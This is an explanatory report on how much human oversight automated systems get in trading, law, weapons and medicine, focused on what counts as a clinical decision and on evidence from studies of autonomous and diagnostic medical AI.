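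EU rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, require firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. A person designated by senior management must authorise each algorithm before its first use and before any substantial update. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem. People therefore approve the algorithm and can stop it, but they do not approve individual trades.

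On August 1, 2012, a faulty update at the US broker Knight Capital began sending millions of unintended orders, and the firm had no working way to halt them. Automated emails had flagged an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it worked. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Many people were watching, but they would have done better with an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. In 2013, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule.

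A kill switch cannot undo a completed trade, and exchanges cancel trades only in narrow cases of clear error, so most of the protection has to come from limits the firm sets in advance. The firm's risk managers can raise or lower those limits within the rules. The rules tend to change after a serious failure.

Credit decisions are slower, and a person can review them individually. If software alone refuses an application, EU data protection law generally entitles the applicant to have a person reconsider it. US federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal but gives no general right to human review. Assessing a loan application is much the same task in both places, and a wrong refusal harms the same kind of person, so the difference must come from lawmakers' views of what applicants are owed.

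Review on request also tends to miss mistaken approvals. People appeal when the software turns them down, but someone who gets a loan she cannot afford has no reason to complain until the repayments start. A clinic that reviewed an agent's decisions only when patients objected would likewise hear from patients whose prescription renewals the agent refused, but much less from those still taking a drug they should have stopped.

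### Lawyers answer for what they file

Courts and professional bodies set the limits in legal practice, mostly by applying existing duties to the new tools. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer who represents a client to sign every filing, certifying that, after reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes the legal arguments have a proper basis. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the profession's existing duties to generative AI. The amount of checking may vary with the tool and the task, but the lawyer remains responsible for the result. An agent may therefore research and draft an entire brief, as long as a lawyer verifies it before filing.

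The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it said yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts in several countries have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings, so the duty to verify does not ensure that lawyers do it.

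Anyone with a legal database can detect an invented case in a minute or two. Finding a good argument that the agent left out is much harder, because the lawyer has to redo some of the research. The opposing side also checks court filings and has every reason to look for mistakes, but private advice to a client and most prescribing get no such check.

The formal limit on AI in legal work has barely changed. Some judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a special certification and then dropped it in 2024. A better model would not remove a lawyer's duty to check its work, though it might reduce how much checking counts as reasonable.

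### Governments write their own rules for weapons

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

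The directive lets a commander exercise judgement by deciding where and when to activate the weapon, for how long, and against what kind of target, and nobody has to approve each target. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. In AI-agent terms, the directive permits approval of a whole mission in advance, though many people who hear "human judgment" probably imagine a person approving each shot.

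Under the directive's firmer requirements, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt, because an attack by many missiles at once may leave no time for a human to decide on each one. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need, so the Pentagon decides when to make exceptions to its own rule.

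At a UN conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026, states agreed to work on new rules for autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, so it falls short of a treaty mandate (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

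The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block a stricter rule. A government also has a reason to loosen its own limits if it fears that its enemies will field faster weapons. Hospitals face less of this pressure, because one that waits for a doctor's signature may lose some time and money to a competitor but does not risk being attacked by it.

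### Comparing the five sectors

The nature of a task explains where people intervene better than it explains how strict the rules are. Cars and trading algorithms act too fast for anyone to approve each action, so people approve the system, limit where or how much it can act, and keep a way to stop it. A lawyer, by contrast, usually has time to read a brief before it goes to court.

Severity, reversibility and who bears the loss do much worse at explaining why a lawyer has to verify a citation while a commander need not approve a target. By those criteria, the stricter rule should apply to the weapon, because a false citation is easy to check and the court can usually strike it out, while a strike on the wrong target may kill a bus full of civilians. Speed is part of the explanation, but many strikes allow time for a person to decide. Power also matters, since judges can punish the lawyers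 who appear before them, while the states most able to build autonomous weapons can refuse to be bound.

| Sector | Who sets the limit | What a person must still do | What it shows about the properties | Where practice departs from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The code's owner | Whatever the owner requires, often reviewing riskier changes | Cheap tests and easy reversal favour autonomy | Agents often review their own code, so the check is not independent |
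| Driverless cars | State regulators and the company | Approve the roads and conditions, and help cars that get stuck | Speed rules out approval of each action, and shared errors justify limits on a whole fleet | California barred freeways but not city streets, which have more pedestrians |
| Finance | Regulators and firms | Authorise and monitor trading algorithms, and in the EU reconsider some credit refusals | Fast, hard-to-undo trades need preset limits and a halt | Rights to human review of the same credit decision differ by country |
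| Legal practice | Courts and professional bodies | Verify and sign each filing | Time to check and harm to clients favour approval beforehand | The duty is strict even where errors are easy to find and correct |
| Weapons | Each government, with international talks under way | In the US, exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force | Fast attacks favour autonomous defence | Grave, irreversible harm to others has not produced a rule that a person approve each target |

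## What counts as a clinical decision

A clinical decision is a judgement about one patient's diagnosis or treatment that leads to action or to a choice not to act. Not acting counts because it can harm a patient as much as the wrong treatment can. A doctor who looks at a mole and sends the patient home without treatment has made a clinical decision.

*What is a medical decision?* (Ofstad, Frich and colleagues, 2016) sorts the decisions doctors made in filmed consultations at a Norwegian hospital into ten categories, from starting a drug to "wait and see". The same team's follow-up, *Clinical decisions presented to patients in hospital encounters*, counted 4,976 decisions in 372 consultations, an average of 13.4 each. Of these, 47 percent were judgements, such as naming the problem or calling a test result good. An older definition would have excluded these judgements because it counted only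 commitments to a course of action.

The Norwegian definition covers statements about a patient's health that carry weight "because it is said by a medical expert", which excludes anything software produces. The definition above drops that requirement so that it can apply to AI. People will still disagree about borderline cases, since even the four doctors who tested the Norwegian categories on the same films fell just short of the usual threshold for reliable agreement.

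### Four kinds of work that are not clinical decisions

Giving general information does not count as a clinical decision. Ofstad and colleagues did not count "Smoking is the most common cause for lung cancer", but they did count "I think you got lung cancer due to smoking", because it is about the patient in the room. Measurements are also only information until someone interprets them. A blood pressure of 140/80 may be too high for a teenager and ideal for a 90-year-old. *Decision tools in health care* (2006) similarly defines a decision tool as software that generates case-specific advice from a patient's data. A drug leaflet does not meet this definition, but a program that reads a patient's kidney results and suggests half the usual dose does. The program is clinical decision support as long as a clinician then makes the decision.

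Carrying out a decision is also separate from making it. A pharmacist who dispenses a signed order, or an agent that transmits it, acts on someone else's judgement. The two are harder to tell apart when a decision covers future events, as 13 percent of the decisions in the Norwegian films did. If a doctor writes that a patient should take two more units of insulin whenever his morning reading is above a given number, software that applies the instruction decides nothing, because the doctor has already decided how each reading changes the dose. If the instruction is to adjust the insulin "as needed", whoever picks the dose decides. A hospital protocol falls in between, since it sets out what to do for patients in general, but someone still has to judge whether it fits this one.

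Administrative work is the easiest to recognise in principle. Ofstad and colleagues counted scheduling a follow-up as a clinical decision, but not ordering a patient's train ticket home. How soon to see the patient again is a clinical question, because three months may be too long to leave a growing lump, while choosing among Tuesday's free slots is administrative. Researchers draw this line in different places. *Getting on the same page*, a study of cancer consultations, included logistical decisions, such as where the patient would receive treatment, and these made up 17 percent of the 378 it counted.

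An insurer decides whether its contract requires it to pay. A plan that doesn't cover cosmetic surgery, for example, can refuse to pay for it without judging anyone's health. A doctor may also consider coverage when making a clinical decision. One doctor in Norway told a patient that muscle stiffness on one statin qualified him for coverage of another.

### Four hard cases

A woman with stomach pain asks a chatbot at 11 p.m. whether she should go to the emergency department, and it tells her to wait until morning. If it considered her symptoms before telling her to wait, it made a clinical decision, whatever disclaimer comes after. Ofstad and colleagues counted both advice and "wait and see" as decisions. The developer might call the answer information because she is free to go anyway, but patients are just as free to ignore a doctor. If the chatbot had only listed the warning signs of appendicitis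 and left her to apply them, it would have given her information, and the developer would only have to make sure the list was accurate. When the chatbot tells people to wait, the developer should find out how many of them needed care that night and set a rule for when it must send someone to a clinician.

The second case is an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's permanent record. Writing down that the patient has had chest pain for two days is clerical, but adding "probably muscular" when the doctor didn't say so is a diagnosis. The doctor can delete the phrase while the note is a draft, and if she signs the note with the phrase in it, she adopts the diagnosis, at least formally. If the software files the note by itself, the phrase becomes a clinical decision once someone relies on it, such as a night doctor who reads it and does not check the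 patient's heart. So a clinic could let an agent file the patient's own account and audit it later, but a clinician should accept the diagnosis and plan before they enter the record. The definition does not capture every danger, since a clerical error such as leaving out a penicillin allergy could kill the patient.

An insurer's denial can be a payment decision or a clinical one. If the policy excludes the treatment for everyone, the denial is about payment. If the insurer says that the treatment is not medically necessary for this patient, it has judged her case, and she will go without unless she can pay. Insurers can reply that they have refused only the money and that her doctor is still free to treat her, which is fair for a cheap drug but hardly for chemotherapy. If such a refusal counts as a clinical decision, someone qualified to judge the treatment should review it, as some insurance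 laws require. Approvals are less of a problem because they leave the treating doctor's decision in place, so an insurer could automate them and still send medical refusals to a person.

Prescription renewals are in dispute in Utah, where AI is renewing prescriptions in a live trial. A renewal seems to be a clinical decision, and Ofstad and colleagues listed maintaining a drug as one, alongside starting, stopping and altering it. A renewal does carry out a doctor's earlier choice of drug and dose, which the agent doesn't change. But an authorisation expires so that someone will look at the patient again, so renewing it includes a judgement that the drug still suits her. If so, the agent has to do more than match the name, drug and dose. It has to find out whether anything relevant has changed, such as her kidney function, and be able to decline.

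Renewing a prescription can be a clinical decision even when it is easy. The definition covers acts that involve judging a patient's case, but it doesn't settle whether a person has to do the judging. Regulators have already let machines do it for some narrow questions.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and treatment works best early. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the sale of IDx-DR, the first device in any field of medicine that it authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The device determines only whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. According to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018), patients who do are referred to an eye specialist,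 and the rest are tested again in a year. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) limits the device to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy.

The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Abràmoff had founded the company that made the device. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the pictures after four hours of training. A specialist centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers could compare its grades with the device's results for 819 people. The device flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it catches) was 87.2 percent and its specificity (the share of healthy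 patients it clears) was 90.7 percent. Both figures exceeded their targets of 85 and 82.5 percent, though the margin of error for sensitivity went as low as 81.8 percent. The device caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

A separate algorithm checks the image quality, and if it is too low, the device gives no diagnosis. This happened to 33 people in the trial. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic that treated the lack of a result as a negative result would have missed them.

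The device's narrow scope is also a drawback. Abràmoff and colleagues found that it did not flag six people with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. The device was not designed to look for either disease, but a patient told to come back in a year may well conclude that her eyes are healthy.

By 2026 several companies were selling such devices in the US. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* record lists three makers, including Digital Diagnostics, the current name of the company that makes IDx-DR. The FDA cleared a fourth company's device, iPredict-DR, in July (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three newer trials of a competitor, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal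 care* (2026), Digital Diagnostics reports that over 1,000 clinics have IDx-DR.

As of May 2026, the FDA's record for this type of device contained one adverse event report, from 2025, concerning glaucoma and raised eye pressure. The report does not establish that a device was at fault. Having only one report is also weak evidence of safety, because a doctor who finds advanced disease years later may never connect it with an old screening result.

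### Signing off normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, decides whether a radiologist needs to read an adult's chest X-ray. If it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, it writes and signs the report. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. ChestLink received European certification for this in 2022.

In *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?*, Oxipit describes how a hospital introduces ChestLink in three stages. The software first runs on old images, then drafts reports that staff monitor, and finally signs reports by itself. The same software is decision support in the second stage and makes clinical decisions in the third, so whether a machine makes a clinical decision depends on what the hospital does with its output.

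In the main independent test, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals through a commercial tool, which Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies as ChestLink. Chest radiologists established the right answers. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1 percent, while the reports that the hospitals' radiologists had written at the time caught 72.3 percent. ChestLink achieved this by clearing few normal images, only 120 of 429, or 7.8 percent of all the X-rays.

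If ChestLink had signed a patient's X-ray report, the chance that the report was wrong would have been about one in 13, because 10 of the 130 reports it would have signed were for images with some abnormality. Nine of the ten abnormalities were unremarkable. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society that published the study, shows examples such as an extra rib and slight wear in the spine. The tenth was pneumonia in a 44-year-old man, which the hospital's own report had also missed.

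The Danish study used old images, so no patient was sent home because of ChestLink's report. According to RSNA, the researchers suggested a larger study on new patients in which radiologists would still review the reports the software had signed. The software should save more work where more patients are healthy. Oxipit (2022) reports that ChestLink cleared 36.4 percent of the normal images in a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care and missed no critical findings, though this is the company's own summary.

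The Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026. Its product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, recommends ChestLink for hospitals that already run a semi-autonomous version. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes a clinic in Kaunas that uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees and drivers, who are mostly healthy.

### Ruling out skin cancer

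In England, a family doctor who suspects skin cancer can refer the patient to an urgent pathway. DERM, an AI system made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses whether the patient's lesion could be cancer. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. If DERM rates it as benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist looking at the picture. Otherwise, a specialist takes over.

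In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS), allows this for adults. The recommendation is conditional and lasts three years while the NHS collects more evidence, according to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*.

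The best-known figures for DERM come from routine use, not a randomised trial. *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) describes an evaluation of more than 33,500 patients. Of the patients DERM cleared, 99.8 percent had no cancer, compared with 98.9 percent of those dermatologists cleared in person. That is two missed cancers per 1,000 cleared patients for DERM versus 11 for dermatologists. But these rates depend on how common cancer is in each group, so if the dermatologists saw higher-risk patients, the comparison makes DERM look better than it should.

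One of DERM's handover rules depends on the patient's skin type rather than the lesion. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends a second read for patients with black or brown skin. DERM seems to perform about as well for them, but there have been too few skin cancers among them to be sure. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says its platform can send patients with the darkest skin types to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them, which affects about 2 to 4 percent of patients. This is a sensible limit on a machine's autonomy because it adds human review where the error rate is least certain.

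In October 2026 Skin Analytics announced a rollout across South East England, calling it the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history (*NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks*). The company's *Helping more people survive skin cancer* lists more than 40 NHS partners and 250,000 assessments. A human probably checked some of these assessments, since NHS England tells each site to use the system autonomously only once the site is confident in how it works locally.

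### Setting insulin doses

Unlike the other three machines, automated insulin pumps treat the patient. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures their glucose every few minutes, and the pump works out how much insulin they need now. The FDA approved the first pump of this kind, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016.

A randomised trial published in 2019 tested a competing system, Control-IQ, in 168 people aged 14 or older with type 1 diabetes. For six months, 112 used the automated system and 56 used a glucose sensor and a pump without that automation. The automated group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent, while the other group's stayed at 59 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but one person in the automated group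 developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin, after a problem with the pump.

The patient still has to enter meals into the pump. If the sensor signal drops out, the pump goes back to the rates programmed for that patient. By 2025 the FDA had extended Control-IQ to children aged two and older and to adults with type 2 diabetes. In 2026 automated pumps are a routine treatment.

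It is more accurate to describe the pump as making clinical decisions within a clinician's limits than as only carrying out a conditional instruction, though this is debatable. A clinician chooses the settings for each patient, but the pump predicts where the patient's glucose is heading and picks doses that nobody specified. A clinician could not practically approve each dose beforehand, because the pump adjusts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Mistakes also show up quickly. The sensor shows the effect of too much insulin within hours, and the patient can eat some sugar, whereas an eye patient with a wrong result may wait a year for the next test.

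### Whether a general-purpose agent could qualify

Each of the four machines handles one narrow question for a defined group of patients, with measured performance and a fixed rule for handing over to a person. When one of the three that read images raises a false alarm, the patient goes to a specialist, who will usually correct it, but no one reviews a miss. These three therefore act alone mainly when they classify a patient as needing no further action.

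General-purpose agents get much broader tasks. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gives the example of asking an agent to "optimize anticoagulation for this patient". The agent would look up guidelines, assess bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend how to monitor the patient. Dinc and Ardic want a clinician to approve any high-impact decision, and note that such agents often fail in the workflow, for instance by using the wrong tool or not reporting that something is unclear. Testing each step separately could miss these failures.

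A developer could meet the first two conditions by restricting what the agent can do. Suppose an agent may only renew existing prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets, for adults with recent lab results, and can only answer "renew" or "send to a clinician". Such an agent resembles ChestLink, even if its language model could also discuss chemotherapy. Clinicians could review a few thousand of its decisions to measure how often it is wrong.

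The handover would be harder to get right than ChestLink's. An X-ray tool receives an image, while a renewal agent may receive a message in which the patient mentions in passing that she fainted on Sunday, and the agent has to recognise that this matters. Fixed questions about fainting, pregnancy and new drugs would help, but no list covers everything a patient might say. A family doctor has also already picked out the patients with a suspicious lesion before DERM is used, whereas nobody does this for a chatbot open to the public.

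Errors would be a much bigger problem for an agent that took over whole consultations. If it made 13.4 decisions per visit, as the Norwegian doctors did, and got 1 percent of them wrong, it would make at least one mistake in about one visit in eight, assuming the errors were independent. Many of its decisions would also have no agreed right answer. A reading centre can grade a retinal image, but good doctors disagree about how far to lower an 80-year-old's blood pressure. To judge such decisions, researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes, which takes longer and requires more patients.

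Updates are a problem even for a narrow agent. The makers of IDx-DR locked the system before its trial, so the results describe the product that the FDA authorised. Developers of general-purpose models replace them every few months. In November 2025 PHTI, an American institute that evaluates health technology, held a workshop on AI that prescribes for high blood pressure. Its report calls full autonomy, in which the AI starts and adjusts drugs without a clinician's oversight, "hypothetical". Participants doubted that anyone could run a randomised trial for every version of a model. They discussed having a regulator validate a principle, such as safe adjustment of medication. The developer could then update the model without applying again, as long as someone kept monitoring the results.

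This would work best if fixed rules set the doses and a new model changed only how the agent talked to patients. If the model itself chooses the doses, an update could change them in ways the original validation never covered. A hospital could rerun the same test cases on each new version, but a few hundred cases would reveal only common errors.

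## Whether AI agents err more than clinicians

The usual reason for keeping a human in charge of clinical decisions is safety. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Clinical errors can be grave and hard to undo.
2. AI agents make such errors.
3. A clinician who reviews an agent's decisions removes more errors than she adds.

Therefore a clinician should decide.

Few people would dispute premise 1. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year. The estimate extrapolates from error rates for a limited number of diseases, and the true number could be 200,000 higher or lower. But errors in some clinical decisions are less severe and easier to reverse than in others, so the argument only weakly supports a rule that covers all clinical decisions.

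Nearly all of those 795,000 people were harmed by human errors, so premise 2, read literally, is as true of clinicians as it is of agents. If an agent made fewer grave errors than the clinician who would otherwise decide, giving her the decision would harm more patients. The conclusion that she should make the decision herself therefore depends on the stronger claim that agents err more than clinicians do. The weaker conclusion that she should check the agent's decisions could hold without that claim, because the two together can do better than either alone.

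### Hard cases on paper

The best-known evidence against the stronger claim is a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study tested MAI-DxO, software that directs a language model through a task (an "orchestrator"). MAI-DxO has the model simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose the next question or test, and challenge each other before settling on an answer.

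An earlier paper on the same system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explains the test. Microsoft's researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI gets a short summary of the case and has to ask for everything else. A separate AI model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only if specifically asked for it. The researchers score the final diagnosis and add up what the visits and tests would have cost.

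MAI-DxO got 83 percent of these cases right. Physicians got 36 percent right when they could use textbooks and the internet and 22 percent when they could not, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). On more typical cases, drawn from records of US emergency admissions, the AI scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

The physicians were primary care doctors and general internists who worked alone. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) points out that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, and that the study included neither. Access to reference works raised the physicians' score by 14 points, and a colleague to consult might have raised it further, but closing the 47-point gap would take a lot of help. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and the AI led by 33 points there.

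Most of the AI's ability came from the underlying model. Begeek reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a simple prompt and no orchestrator, scored 78.9 percent on the hard cases. The orchestrator added about four points and cut the simulated cost per case from $8,400 to around $5,400. It made almost no difference on the emergency cases. The newer GPT-5.5 scored about 72 percent by itself but almost 87 percent with the orchestrator, so a clinic can't assume that a newer model will be better at its particular task.

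Another system, DeepRare, which diagnoses rare diseases, did well against doctors with more relevant experience. It and five doctors, each with more than a decade in practice, received the same data on 163 difficult cases. Labmedica's *AI model outperforms clinicians in rare disease detection* reports that DeepRare's first answer was right 64.4 percent of the time and the doctors' 54.6 percent. That lead of about 10 points is much smaller than Microsoft's, perhaps because of the doctors' experience, though the cases were also different.

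### Real records and real patients

In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, published a study comparing OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, with two senior physicians on the records of 76 emergency patients. Using only the information available when the patient arrived, o1 gave the right diagnosis or something very close in 67 percent of cases, and the physicians did so in 55 and 50 percent. With the additional information available by the time of admission to a ward, o1 scored 82 percent and the physicians 79 and 70 percent, so o1's lead over the better physician shrank from 12 percentage points to 3. o1 only read the records of patients whom the hospital had already treated, although Michigan Public reported the study under the headline *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

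Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) studied AI in a setting closer to ordinary care in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations in AI-Assisted Virtual Urgent Care Visits*. At a Los Angeles telehealth service, an AI made by the company K Health questioned patients by text and suggested a diagnosis and treatment before a physician took over. Expert reviewers later compared the AI's and physicians' recommendations for 461 visits. They rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77 percent of visits and potentially harmful in 2.8 percent, compared with 67 percent and 4.6 percent for the physicians'. K Health paid for the study. Because the study left out visits where the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything, it is better evidence for an agent that passes doubtful cases to a physician than for one that handles every patient.

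The researchers in Los Angeles reviewed old visits, while *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) was planned in advance and followed patients as they went through it. Google's chatbot AMIE interviewed 100 adults by text in the days before their urgent care appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic, asking about their symptoms and telling them what the problem might be. A doctor watched each conversation live, with instructions to stop it if the patient was at risk or very upset, and never had to. That is encouraging, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3 percent.

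Eight weeks later, three internists reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and agreed on a final diagnosis for each. It was among AMIE's first seven suggestions for 90 percent of patients, among the first three for 75 percent, and first for 56 percent. The 90 percent matters most for an agent that advises a doctor, because the doctor can choose from the list. An agent treating patients by itself would have to act on the list, and its top suggestion would have been wrong for 44 percent of them. That 44 percent is not a failure rate, because doctors also treat people without being sure of the diagnosis.

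Other doctors then rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

However, the clinic sent AMIE's transcript, including its list of diagnoses, to the clinicians before the visit, and most of those who answered a survey had been able to read it. The clinicians could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test ever confirmed the final diagnosis, so the researchers were often scoring AMIE against a clinician's judgement that AMIE may have influenced.

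The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already redirected emergencies, and the researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Participants needed a computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a faster version of the underlying model, so the figures combine results from both versions. No one received AMIE's treatment plans, so the study provides little evidence about how safe the chatbot would be if it treated patients.

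Larger studies are planned. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announces a randomised trial by Google and Included Health, a US healthcare provider, that will compare Google's AI with standard practice for patients across the country. Microsoft is planning a study at Beth Israel Deaconess that will test whether MAI-DxO can judge how urgently people in the emergency waiting room need care, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Begeek adds that the patients will get their normal care and talk to the AI in parallel, so the researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The study will therefore not show what happens when a patient follows the AI's recommendation instead.

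### What a case score leaves out

A written case already contains a lot of clinical work. Michigan Public illustrates the Boston study with a patient who has a blood clot in the lung and who improves and then gets worse. The medical team suspects that the drug isn't working. The AI finds a history of lupus in the records and correctly suggests that the lupus has inflamed the patient's heart. Somebody had to diagnose the lupus and record it before the AI could find it.

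Records can also be wrong about why the patient came. Two people had to leave the AMIE study because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart, pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. An agent that relied on the chart would have worked on the wrong problem. In AMIE's favour, the patients' real reasons came out while they were talking to it.

Nobody examines a patient in a simulated case. If the player asks about the abdomen, the gatekeeper may answer that it is tender on the lower right, which a doctor originally found by pressing on it and watching the patient's face. An agent that works only with text needs someone else to examine the patient competently. This matters a great deal for stomach pain but hardly at all for most prescription renewals, which doctors also tend to approve without an examination.

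Diagnosis also requires noticing what is missing. Microsoft's test captures this better than the multiple-choice exams that researchers used to rely on, because the AI has to decide what to ask. Dominic King, who runs the company's health unit, told reporters that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". But the gatekeeper has the whole file and answers accurately, while a patient may forget that she takes a blood thinner. The player also doesn't have to work out whether a case is unusual, because they all are, whereas a family doctor sees dozens of tired people and has to notice the one whose tiredness isn't ordinary. And since none of the 304 patients is healthy, the score doesn't measure how often the AI would send healthy people for needless biopsies.

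According to M3 Global Research, Rao and colleagues found in a 2026 *JAMA Network Open* paper that language models also tend to settle on one diagnosis while several are still possible. They concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions alone.

Accuracy scores also hide differences between failures. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of web agents that gave a zero both to an agent that declined to answer and to one that leaked the user's credit card details. Under the same scoring, a medical agent that passes a confusing case to a doctor would get the same score as one that orders the wrong drug, since neither solved the case. The paper also describes medical agents that rarely invented facts when tested separately but did so at rates approaching 14 percent when connected, because later agents filled the gaps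 that earlier ones had left. According to a review it cites, 83 percent of evaluations of AI agents measure technical correctness and only 5 percent look at how the agents behave over time.

### When the public asks a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, is the clearest demonstration that knowledge is not enough. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a terrible headache on a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked. Most people in the control group used a search engine.

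Given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. When ordinary people used the same models, they identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2 percent of the time. Neither result was better than the control group's.

The transcripts suggest that participants and chatbots both contributed to the errors. Many participants left out important symptoms, and the chatbots often didn't ask about them. When a chatbot did mention the right condition, people didn't always pick it out from the other suggestions. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to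 get emergency care.

These numbers may not hold for real patients or newer models. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone who is really in pain may describe it better or worse. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. A newer one may ask better questions, as AMIE did with its patients in Boston, but a higher exam score would not be evidence of this, because the older models already did well on the written scenarios.

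A chatbot may also fail to recognise an emergency even when the description is complete. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offers for health questions. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied each in 16 ways, giving 960 answers. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes. But in 52 percent of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, such as telling people with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. It was also more likely to play down borderline cases if the description mentioned a relative who thought the symptoms were not serious. The study did not test nurses on telephone advice lines with the same cases, so it shows that the chatbot was unsafe for this purpose but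 not that it was worse than the nurses.

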